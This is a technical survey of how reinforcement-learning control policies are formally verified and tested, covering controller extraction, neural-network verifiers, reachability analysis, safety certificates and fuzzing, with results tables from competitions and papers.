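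Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, replace a recurrent policy's hidden state with a finite set of memory nodes. They insert a small network that compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, which gives at most 3^B nodes. They then run the modified policy and record how the node changes after each action and observation. The resulting finite-state controller has a table of action probabilities for each node and observation, and a table of moves between nodes. A model checker can analyse the Markov chain whose states are pairs of a task state and a memory node.

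In the paper's small example, the policy starts in one of three states that look identical and must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. A two-node controller can go up first and then down, which meets the requirement.

If a controller fails the check, the model checker's results show which pairs of state and node are critical to the failure, and these pairs serve as the counterexample. Carr and colleagues then choose between two possible remedies based on how random the controller's actions are in the critical pairs. They measure randomness by the entropy, −Σ μ(a) log μ(a), where μ(a) is the probability of action a and the base of the logarithm is the number of actions. Entropy is 0 if the controller always takes the same action and 1 if it is equally likely to take any of them.

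High average entropy suggests that the network was trained on too few examples of these situations, so the program generates new training runs from the critical states and retrains the network. Low entropy means that the controller assigns high probability to wrong actions, so the program adds memory. The one-node controller above has entropy 0, so the program adds a second node.

On a grid with a moving obstacle and about 800,000 states, the extracted controller reached the goal safely with probability 0.98. A version with 4 million states took 17 hours and gave a probability of 0.97. An existing POMDP solver ran out of memory on a grid with 2,725 states, but on a smaller grid it slightly outperformed the extracted controller (0.93 against 0.92). The networks in these experiments learned by imitating a policy computed from the full state rather than by trial and error. Carr and colleagues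 state that the guarantees for the controller do not directly apply to the recurrent network.

### Does the proof cover the network?

Developers usually report how often the extracted policy picks the same action as the network. Suppose the two policies agree in 99% of states. If disagreements were independent from step to step, the chance of no disagreement in a 200-step run would be 0.99^200 ≈ 0.13. In the other 87% of runs, the policies would choose different actions at least once, and from then on they may be in different states. For a 99% chance of agreeing throughout the run, they would have to agree in 99.995% of states.

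In practice, disagreements tend to cluster, because consecutive states are similar and a tree that is wrong in one is often wrong in the next. An agreement of 99% means two disagreements per 200-step run on average. The two policies could disagree at every step in 1% of runs and never in the rest, or at exactly two steps in every run. The share of runs that diverge can therefore be anything from 1% to 100%.

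A simpler policy can also diverge from the network without failing. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a tree that succeeded in all 50 test runs but rapidly switched the direction of its force where the network acted smoothly. But a few disagreements can make every run fail, as they did for Gross's taxi network. Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor where one disagreement is enough. The best policy walks left and turns off at the last junction to collect a reward, and an otherwise identical policy that misses that turn earns nothing.

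Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, ran into this problem with five simulated drones that search a grid for targets and send each other messages. Their trees matched the networks in 97.9% of sampled decisions, and the model checker gave a collision probability of 0.3%. A bound that does not assume independence adds up the chances of disagreement at each step:

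p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H·ε

Here p is the probability of failure, H is the number of steps and ε is the rate of disagreement. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the bound is 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore also simulated the networks for 10,000 runs. The drones collided in 0.2% of runs, close to the figure for the trees, and captured all the targets in 48.2%, against 43.8% for the trees. The collision figures are probably close because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells. This is decent evidence that drones controlled by the networks rarely collide, but it comes from the simulation and doesn't depend on the trees. The model checker did not analyse the exact trees either, since the model adds some random actions and estimates the other drones' behaviour from samples.

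Sometimes the simpler policy can be proved to match the original. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) treats a tree's thresholds and actions as unknowns in a set of constraints, and every solution is a tree that matches a given policy in each state of a finite MDP. A proof about such a tree therefore also covers the original policy. However, COOL-MC can verify a memoryless network on a finite MDP directly, so the main benefit of the tree there is that people can read it. For a controller extracted from a network with continuous memory, *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) separates proving a property of the controller from showing that the property also holds for the network. The second step needs further assumptions, which finite experiments alone do not establish.

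### Deploying the simpler policy

The simplest solution is to deploy the simpler, verified policy instead of the network. The proof then applies to the deployed policy, provided the environment model is accurate, but that policy may perform worse than the network.

This loss is often small. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning and extracted controllers with about three memory nodes. König and colleagues avoid extraction by training trees directly with reinforcement learning. When their verifier finds a region of states that may lead to a violation, they trace that region back to earlier states, start half of the new training runs from those states, and verify the retrained tree.

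| Study and task | Size of system | Original policy | Verified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hudák and colleagues, intercepting a target | 130,000 states | Succeeds with probability 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hudák and colleagues, drone | 520,000 states | Succeeds with probability 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Farooq and Iqbal, five drones | About 160,000 states for each pair of drones | Captures all targets in 48.2% of runs | 43.8% |
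| König and colleagues, driving a car out of a valley | 2 continuous variables | Mean return 84 | 92 |
| König and colleagues, CartPole | 4 continuous variables | Mean return 496 | 423 |

In König and colleagues' study, the original policy is the tree before retraining. In the valley task, 53 of 60 retraining attempts ended with a proof that the car gets out within 200 steps from every permitted start. When the same loop ran without the counterexamples, 46 attempts did. In CartPole, retraining raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no tree reached 200, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score also fell by 15%. They think this is because retraining runs stopped at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps.

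Extraction loses more performance when one controller has to work in many versions of a task. Hudák and colleagues tested this on sets of up to 12,000 related POMDPs. On one set, the performance gap between the network and its controller widened as the network improved. When they let the imitating network keep continuous memory, it performed about as well as the original, so the loss came from reducing the memory to a few nodes, the step that makes the controller verifiable.

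## What can be proved about a neural policy when its states are continuous?

A CartPole network takes four real numbers as input, so no program can query it in every one of the infinitely many possible states. Some verifiers instead take a whole range of positions, velocities and angles at once and work out what the network can output anywhere in that range. The result applies to the network itself, so there is no need to extract a decision tree first.

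These methods can now prove properties of a single decision even for some very large networks. Proofs about whole runs are much harder because small errors in the calculation build up from step to step.

### A single decision

Marzari and colleagues define a one-step verification problem by a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The policy violates the property if f(x) is in Y for at least one x in X. X is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input variable. In the earlier CartPole check, the box contains the states in which the pole leans right by 5° to 10° and is still falling, and Y contains every output in which a push to the left scores higher than a push to the right.

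The proof's usefulness depends on the engineer's choice of X and Y. A counterexample can also be harmless, because the box may include states that the policy never reaches.

Most networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and replaces the negative sums with 0. If every sum kept the same sign throughout the box, the network would be a linear function there and the check would be easy. Sums that are positive in one part of the box and negative in another make the check harder.

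A network with two ReLUs is enough to show this:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1.

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. This holds because at most one of the two terms can be positive, so y is the distance between x₁ and x₂. A verifier has to establish the bound from the weights alone.

### Solving constraints

One way to prove the property is to go through the cases. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, giving 0. If the first is active and the second inactive, x₁ ≥ x₂ and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. The opposite case works the same way. If both are active or both inactive, x₁ and x₂ must be equal and y is 0. So the property holds in all four cases.

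Each case contains only linear constraints, which standard solvers handle quickly. But a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The program adds the opposite of the property, here y > 1, to the constraints and looks for a solution. Each ReLU gets one variable for its input and one for its output, which can temporarily break the ReLU rule. The program then repeatedly picks a variable that is outside its limits, or a pair that breaks the rule, and corrects it. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when these corrections are not enough. If it finds values that satisfy all the constraints and the ReLU rule, they are a counterexample, and if no case has such values, the property holds.

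The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 neural networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and scores five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had verified only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

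Marzari and colleagues list Marabou, a verifier developed from Reluplex, as sound and complete. Barring bugs and rounding errors, a sound verifier never reports a property as proved when the network lacks it. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time and memory.

A solver may need a long time because the problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a solver can still be fast on the networks that engineers train in practice.

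### Propagating bounds and splitting

The other main approach doesn't look for a solution. It calculates limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before.

The simplest version uses intervals. In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of x₂ − x₁, and adding the two ReLUs gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 2. This range is an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain every possible output but may also contain impossible ones. If an over-approximation contains no forbidden outputs, the property holds. This one does contain some, so the calculation doesn't show whether the property holds. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent. For y to reach 2, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ would both have to equal 1, which is impossible because each is the negative of the other.

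Splitting the box helps. If x₁ is at most 0.5, the first ReLU is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1. If x₁ is at least 0.5, these limits swap, so y ≤ 1.5 in both cases. Splitting the range of x₁ into n equal parts gives y ≤ 1 + 1/n, so no number of splits along x₁ alone will prove the property. Splitting both x₁ and x₂ at 0.5 gives four boxes, and intervals then give y ≤ 1 in each, so the choice of where to split can matter more than the number of splits.

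Modern verifiers keep more of the connection between values by using straight lines as bounds. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins the two ends of its graph. Applied to both terms, this gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the property follows without splitting. This rarely happens in deeper networks, because the gap between the ReLU and its linear bound grows from layer to layer.

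The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with splitting. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on a ReLU with input z, and the program adjusts the slope α to get the tightest result. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem, often into the active and inactive cases of one ReLU, and uses the extra condition to tighten the bounds in each branch. It drops the branches where the bounds prove the property and keeps splitting the rest. This procedure, known as branch and bound, runs well on graphics processors because they can handle many branches at once.

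α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The ACAS Xu networks were among the benchmarks, with ten properties that make up 186 separate checks. When researchers first ran these, a check took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

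ACAS Xu is therefore no longer a hard test for a verifier, but the prototype violated the property being tested in 47 of the 186 checks, each shown by a counterexample. The other 139 checks ended in a proof that the property holds.

The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties specified for it, each about small changes to one picture. These results do not carry over to control policies of the same size. A small change to one picture probably leaves most ReLUs on the same side of zero, whereas a useful property of a policy may cover a large part of its state space.

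In a benchmark closer to control, an aircraft uses a camera to stay on the centre line of a taxiway. The network has about 203,000 parameters and includes an image generator that stands in for the camera, so its only inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. The property to prove is that, in each region of states, the controller's output stays within a fixed margin of a linear formula for that region. α,β-CROWN and eight other tools solved all 60 instances. Such a proof covers only one step, but it can help with whole runs because an engineer can then analyse the linear formulas and the margin instead of the network.

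Marzari and colleagues studied policies for CartPole and other reinforcement-learning tasks and found that programs based on bound propagation began to outperform exact solvers as the number of properties grew. They still recommend constraint solvers for debugging, where a developer wants a concrete state in which the policy fails.

### Mapping where the policy goes wrong

Enumeration methods compute the set of all inputs in X for which the network chooses a forbidden action. A developer can then see whether the policy fails only in a small region of X or across half of it, which a single counterexample cannot show.

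Suppose that in the two-ReLU network, any output above 0.5 is forbidden. The unsafe inputs then form two triangles in opposite corners of the square, covering a quarter of its area in total. An exact method returns the triangles, while a method that needs less computation might collect small boxes that lie wholly inside them. With boxes of side 1/4, only two fit, and they cover half of the unsafe area. With side 1/8, twelve boxes cover 75%, and with side 1/16, 56 boxes cover 87.5%. The boxes must shrink to fit along the triangles' diagonal edges, so covering more of the unsafe area takes many more of them.

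Exact enumeration is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem, whereas the yes-or-no check only has to determine whether one exists. Marzari and colleagues compare an exact method with three approximate ones: PREMAP, which uses sound bounds, and ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, which use sampling and accept a small error. Each table entry gives the share of the unsafe region that the method found, its error and its running time. VCAS gives pilots climb and descent advisories, and in Dubin's rejoin an aircraft has to join another in formation.

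| Task | Exact | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 100%, 0%, 6,352 s | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 s | 90.48%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole | – | 75.5%, 0%, 32.37 s | 76.47%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | – | 75.1%, 0%, 85.42 s | 76.51%, 0.5%, 12.2 s | 75.63%, 0.3%, 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | – | 78.7%, 0%, 656.47 s | 85.02%, 0.3%, 260.23 s | 90.08%, 0.3%, 66 s |

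On VCAS, PREMAP was about 500 times as fast as the exact method and missed 9.2% of the unsafe region. Many of the coverage figures are just above 75% or 90%, which suggests that the programs stopped when they reached a target. If so, the times are more informative than the coverage figures. Both sampling methods were faster than PREMAP on every task. ε-ProVe was fastest on CartPole and Lunar Lander, and RF-ProVe was fastest on the other two.

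Whether 75% is enough depends on what the map is for. A developer who wants to know where to collect more training data can start with three quarters of the unsafe region. Someone who wants to block the policy from acting in unsafe states cannot rely on this map alone, because the policy would still choose forbidden actions in the missing quarter. They need an over-approximation, which contains the whole unsafe region and some safe states. Methods for computing one exist, but they also scale poorly to large policies.

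### Following a whole run

Some verifiers cover whole runs by following the network and its environment together. Their method is called reachability analysis, and in outline it works like this:

1. Start with a set that contains every permitted starting state.
2. Bound the network's output over that set.
3. Use the equations of the environment to compute a new set that contains every state the system can be in until the policy acts again.
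4. Check whether the new set touches an unsafe state. If it does not, go back to step 2 with the new set.
5. Stop at the time limit, or when a set does touch an unsafe state. In the second case, try again with tighter bounds or with the starting set cut into smaller pieces.

If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, no run of the modelled system can fail within the time limit. If one does, the system may still never reach that state, because the sets are over-approximations. Most tools therefore also simulate individual runs to look for real failures.

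Over-approximations tend to grow with the number of steps. Suppose a system has a single state variable x, its next state is x + u, and the network always outputs u = −x/2. Each step then halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

Interval bounds do not capture this. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the bounds on x + u are −1.5 and 1.5. The interval grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it reaches from about −58 to 58. As in the earlier example, the calculation ignores how u depends on x. It allows x = 1 together with u = 0.5, although the network would output −0.5 when x = 1.

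Line bounds preserve the connection between the state x and the action u. If u is provably within e of −x/2, the next state is within e of x/2. Each step then turns a set of radius r into one of radius r/2 + e, and the radius settles at 2e. It stays this small only because the controller pulls states together. In a system that drives them apart, such as a pole that has begun to fall, each step enlarges the errors from earlier steps. The error e also depends on the size of the set, because more ReLU inputs can change sign in a larger set. This loosens the bounds and makes the next set larger still.

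### How far reachability analysis gets

A second annual competition covers these closed-loop problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which four programs attempted twelve benchmarks. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The table shows selected results for three of the programs.

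| Task | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor: reach and hold a height | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, training on sets | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| CartPole: settle in the centre | 4 | 500 | 227 s, from fewer starts | no proof | no proof |
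| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |

The two navigation rows are the most useful for a developer because they show that the way a policy is trained can determine whether it can be verified later. Both controllers learned the same task by reinforcement learning and have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The second was trained on small sets of states instead of single states, which makes its output less sensitive to small changes in its input. CORA verified the second controller about 180 times as fast as the first. CROWN-Reach had to cut the starting set into 640 pieces for the first controller and only 25 for the second.

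CartPole was difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent steps make the over-approximation worse. CORA's proof starts from a box 40% as wide as the benchmark requires in each of the four dimensions, so it covers only 2.6% of the required volume. It is also smaller than Gymnasium's default range of starting states. The result is strong within that box, since it shows that the pole and the cart stay within their limits and settle almost exactly in the centre.

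By comparison, König and colleagues could not verify any of their CartPole trees for 200 steps. The two results concern different physical models. The trees also switch between a full push left and a full push right, so a set of states that straddles a threshold splits in two. The network's output changes gradually, which probably makes the sets easier to follow.

No program has solved the docking benchmark, whose controller was trained with reinforcement learning. In it, a spacecraft approaches another and must stay below a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks. Simulated runs appear to obey the limit, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit's curved formula. The starting set probably adds to the problem. At the nearest starting point, the limit is about 0.403 and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396, so even a small over-approximation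 exceeds the limit. JuliaReach found a proof, but only after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

The programs also found real violations. Three of them found runs in which the controller lets a simulated airplane leave its permitted range, and one of these runs starts with every variable at its highest permitted value. In the VCAS benchmark, the result depends on the aircraft's initial descent rate and how the pilot responds. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the programs checked only a pilot who always picks the middle option and one who always picks the worst.

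A proof can also depend on how the model treats time. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. Three programs proved that the pendulum meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously, and under that assumption the same controller fails. An engineer has to know which assumption matches the real hardware.

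The set of solved benchmarks hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some. The competition also provides limited evidence about reinforcement learning, because its report mentions it only for the navigation and docking controllers. Many of the others learned by imitating a conventional controller. Marzari and colleagues list the lack of standard multi-step benchmarks for reinforcement-learning policies as an open problem.

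### Failing actuators and random actions

The reachability methods above treat the environment as deterministic or allow any disturbance within fixed limits. In many systems some disturbances are much more likely than others, and a worst-case analysis would reject a policy over an event that almost never happens.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) combines reachable sets with the kind of model checking that COOL-MC uses. Its method, MOSAIC, assumes that the environment is deterministic but that the controller's actions sometimes go wrong. For example, an action may have some probability of not happening or of happening twice. MOSAIC bounds the probability of a failure within k steps.

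MOSAIC represents the continuous states as boxes and builds a finite model in which each box is one state. In COOL-MC, each state has a single action, so the model is a Markov chain. A MOSAIC box, however, can contain both states where the policy pushes left and states where it pushes right. MOSAIC therefore splits the box into parts that each have a single action, and the model treats these parts as alternatives. For each part, MOSAIC lists the possible faults with their probabilities and computes the box that each fault leads to. The resulting model is an MDP whose "choices" represent uncertainty about where in the box the real state lies.

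A model checker then computes the highest failure probability over all choices. Bacci and Parker prove that the true probability from any state in the box is no higher than this. Suppose the failure probability is at most 0.02 in the part of the box where the policy pushes left, and at most 0.05 in the rest. The bound for the whole box is then 0.05. Cutting the box in two would give the left-pushing states their own bound of 0.02, so MOSAIC repeatedly refines its boxes to tighten the bounds.

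The method produces a map of starting states with a guaranteed upper limit on the failure probability for each region. A high limit does not show that a region is dangerous, since it may only reflect coarse boxes. In the simplest fault model, a failed action leaves the state unchanged. This is unrealistic for a moving cart, which keeps rolling when its motor fails. The paper tests the method on two small systems, a cart-pole and a pendulum.

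MOSAIC requires a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the approach to policies that choose actions at random. Within one box, such a policy might push left with a probability of 0.6 in one state and 0.8 in another. The method therefore uses an interval MDP as its model, in which a transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The model checker again takes the worst case, and the method splits boxes further to narrow the ranges.

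### Certificates for runs of any length

Reachability analysis and MOSAIC cover runs only up to a time limit. A certificate can cover runs of any length because it replaces the step-by-step calculation with conditions on a single step.

A barrier certificate is a function h that separates the states a run can reach from the unsafe ones. Let s′ be the state that follows s when the policy chooses the action. Three conditions must hold:

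1. h(s) ≥ 0 in every starting state.
2. h(s) < 0 in every unsafe state.
3. If h(s) ≥ 0, then h(s′) ≥ 0.

A run starts with h at or above zero, and the third condition keeps h there at every later step, so the run can never enter an unsafe state.

Suppose that in the one-variable system from earlier, every state outside the range from −1 to 1 is unsafe. Reachability with intervals failed at the first step because the set grew to ±1.5. With the certificate h(x) = 1 − |x|, the third condition requires only that every state between −1 and 1 lead to another state in that range. Intervals can prove this if the verifier splits the range at zero. For x between 0 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0, so the next state lies between −0.5 and 1. The other half is symmetric, so these two calculations cover all future steps.

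A Lyapunov certificate proves that the system settles at a target state, which a barrier certificate does not. It is a function V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The verifier must show that V falls at every step, so that V(s′) < V(s), from every state other than the target in some region V(s) < c. A run that starts in this region then stays there and, under mild conditions, converges to the target. In the example, V(x) = x² works because each step divides V by four.

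For a real policy, developers must first find the function, and they often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. A trained certificate can be wrong, so its conditions need a proof of their own. Marzari and colleagues point out that this shifts the verification problem to the certificate without removing it. However, good tools exist for the new problem. If the policy, the environment's equations and the certificate are combined into one large network, each condition becomes a one-step property that α,β-CROWN can check.

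The 2026 network competition had two benchmarks of this kind. The first, cersyve, has control tasks with two to six state variables and combined networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A verifier has to show, for every state in a bounded space, that the certificate's safe region excludes all unsafe states and that runs starting in the region stay there. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all 12 instances, with six certificates passing and six failing. Each task comes with one certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after, so the first round of training probably never produced a valid certificate.

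The second benchmark tests whether Lyapunov conditions hold for a simulated quadrotor that moves in a plane. Its results show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The network has just 275 parameters, but only two tools produced any proofs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers wrote in two months with the AI tool Claude Code, each solved all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The next best program found nine counterexamples and no proofs.

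Two features of the quadrotor benchmark limit how far its proofs apply to a deployed policy. First, the benchmark models the environment with a small neural network that approximates the real equations, so the proofs cover only the approximation unless someone also bounds its error. Second, the controller and its certificate were trained together, with verification in mind. A developer who starts with a finished reinforcement-learning policy may find no working certificate. That would not show that the policy is unsafe, because a valid certificate might exist outside the family of functions searched.

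Engineers can also use a barrier certificate at runtime to reject or change any action that would take h below zero. The guarantee then covers the policy together with this filter, but the policy alone may still be unsafe.

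## How do testers search for runs in which the policy fails?

Proofs about whole runs have so far covered only small networks and tasks with few state variables. For larger systems, developers run the policy in a simulator and look for failures. A recorded failure shows that the policy can fail in the simulator, but a search that finds no failures may have missed some.

Testers vary the starting configuration. In a parking task that several of the studies below use, this is 24 numbers: the target slot, the car's heading, its two coordinates, and a 0 or 1 for each of 20 slots to mark other parked cars. The configuration has 47 numbers for the joints of a simulated humanoid, and 66 for the route, weather and other vehicles in the driving simulator CARLA. Nobody can try every combination, and a single run can take tens of seconds, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DreamTest*. The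 search methods differ in how they pick the next starting configuration and what information they need to pick it.

### Random sampling and replay

Random sampling draws each run's starting conditions independently from the permitted range. If the policy fails with probability p on each run, the first failure takes 1/p runs on average. For the simulated driving policies that Uesato and colleagues tested, the first failure took a median of about 1,000 runs.

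An alternative that takes little compute is to rerun the starts from which the policy failed during training, most recent first. On the humanoid task, this cut the median number of runs needed to find a failure from 110,000 to about 10,000. But a policy may have learned to handle those starts without becoming safe elsewhere. This happened with one of the five humanoid policies, and Uesato and colleagues had to go back to random sampling.

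### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing, where a program makes small changes to existing inputs in the hope of crashing another program. Applied to a policy, it works like this:

1. Run the policy from random starts and keep these starts in a pool.
2. Pick a start from the pool, favouring those that look promising.
3. Change it slightly and run the policy again.
4. If the run fails, record the failure.
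5. If it passes but earned less reward than the run from the original start, or visited unfamiliar states, add the new start to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 2 until time runs out.

"Promising" needs a definition. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, present a fuzzer called CureFuzz that gives each start s the score

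E(s) = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd

and picks starts with probability proportional to E. Here r is the total reward of the run, so poor runs score higher. The sensitivity d is the distance between the final states of two runs whose starts differ by a tiny amount. The novelty i comes from two small neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on every state the fuzzer visits. The second network does well on familiar states and badly on new ones, so its average error over a run measures how new the run is. The constants α, β and γ set the balance between the three terms. Without the novelty measure, CureFuzz found 367 failures in 12 hours on BipedalWalker, a task in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. With it, CureFuzz found 658.

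### Learning to predict failures

A good policy fails too rarely to provide many examples of failure. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a predictor on runs of weaker versions of the policy from earlier in training. These versions fail more often, and often from starting configurations similar to those where the final policy fails. The predictor uses the starting configuration and the stage of training to estimate the probability of failure. The tester then draws many random starting configurations but runs the policy only from the one with the highest estimate, repeating this until a run fails.

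The median number of runs needed to find a failure fell to 5 on the driving task and 33 on the humanoid, 198 and 3,100 times fewer than with random sampling. With the predictor's training time included, the search was 27 and 61 times faster. However, if the finished policy fails in ways that its earlier versions never did, the predictor has no examples of those failures to learn from.

Deliberately choosing difficult starts also makes the observed failure rate far too high. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving each failure a weight. If the search picks some start 100 times as often as ordinary sampling would, a failure from it counts as 1/100. In general,

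estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ c(xₜ) · P(xₜ)/Q(xₜ),

where c is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, P is the ordinary probability of the start xₜ, and Q is the probability with which the search picks it. On the humanoid, 15,000 runs were enough to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability, compared with 510,000 for random sampling. The weak point is a start that fails but that the predictor considers safe. The search will rarely try it, so the estimate will usually be too low.

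*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents a tool called Indago, which changes the starts as well as ranking them. Indago takes a start that caused a failure in training, computes which of its numbers most influences the predicted failure, and changes that number. In the paper's parking example, this might mean turning the car to face away from its slot. Indago found 50% more failures than the ranking method of Uesato and colleagues on parking, humanoid and self-driving tasks. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) adds a second goal to the search, favouring starts that differ from each other.

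Xu and colleagues found two problems with how researchers had evaluated such tools. First, the training log records how the policy performed during training, and 2% to 10% of the outcomes changed when they reran the finished policy from the same starting conditions. Second, a search that begins with known failures can return those same failures. In one of their experiments on DonkeyCar, a driving simulator, a search found an average of 36.8 failures, 33.0 of which were exact copies of failures in the log.

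They therefore counted only new failures among 50 runs. Their own tool, DreamTest, learns from the log to imitate the policy and the environment, and predicts how a whole run would go. The figures below are averages over ten repetitions, each combining ten predictors.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indago's predictor, ranking random starts | 2.7 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| Indago's predictor, best search from known failures | 11.2 | 17.6 | 5.5 |
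| DreamTest, best search or ranking | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |

Searching from known failures still beat ranking by a wide margin on the parking task, but not on DonkeyCar. DreamTest's lead on the humanoid was not statistically significant. Random sampling found less than one new failure on the parking task and on DonkeyCar, and at most four on the humanoid, so the results in all three rows are a large improvement over it when runs take a lot of time or compute.

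### Genetic search and backtracking

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of tests, combines pairs of the best ones and randomly changes the results. Indago can use one to combine two parking starts, for example by taking the target slot from one and everything else from the other. STARLA, which Zolfagharian and colleagues published in 2023, applies a genetic algorithm to whole runs. According to Lin and colleagues, it uses the policy's Q-values to turn the states of a run into a string of zeros and ones. A separate model predicts from this string how likely the run is to fail, and the genetic algorithm looks for runs with a high predicted chance of failure. The comparison by He and colleagues excludes STARLA because it works only for deep Q-learning and needs access to the network's internals.

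Tappler and colleagues (2022) search the environment before they test the policy. Their program, as Biagiola and Tonella describe it, tries sequences of actions until one solves the task, and backs up whenever it reaches an unsafe state. It records boundary states, from which one action leads straight to failure while another lets the run continue. In CartPole, a boundary state might have the pole close to 12° on the right and still falling, so that a push left ends the run and a push right could save it. Each test replays the actions that lead towards a boundary state and then lets the policy take over. According to He and colleagues, the method does not directly suit deterministic policies in environments that involve chance.

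### Hard tasks first

Fuzzers use reward to guide their search toward failures. Reward gives little guidance when a policy is well trained, because the policy earns high reward almost everywhere. In CartPole, every passing run earns the same reward. Lin and colleagues therefore designed Prior Random Testing, which ignores the results of earlier runs. It uses a person's judgement about which starting states are hard and otherwise spreads its tests evenly.

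Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 has already been tested at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The end of the range, at 1, is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, while the middle of the widest gap, at 0.5, is only 0.2 from its nearest, so the next test goes near 1 and the one after that near 0.5. The method therefore favours the ends of the range, where the hard starts often are. When there are several numbers, it picks the one with the largest gap, chooses a value for it, keeps only the earlier tests with similar values of that number, and repeats this for the remaining numbers. If the hard starts lie in the middle, the tester can supply a formula that swaps the middle and the ends. Lin and colleagues did this for Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, because they expected a car at rest at the bottom to have the most trouble.

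The tested policies each fail on 56 to 226 of 100,000 random starts. The table shows the number of runs needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random sampling | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Saving over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 87% |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 616 | 614 | 87% |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 80% |
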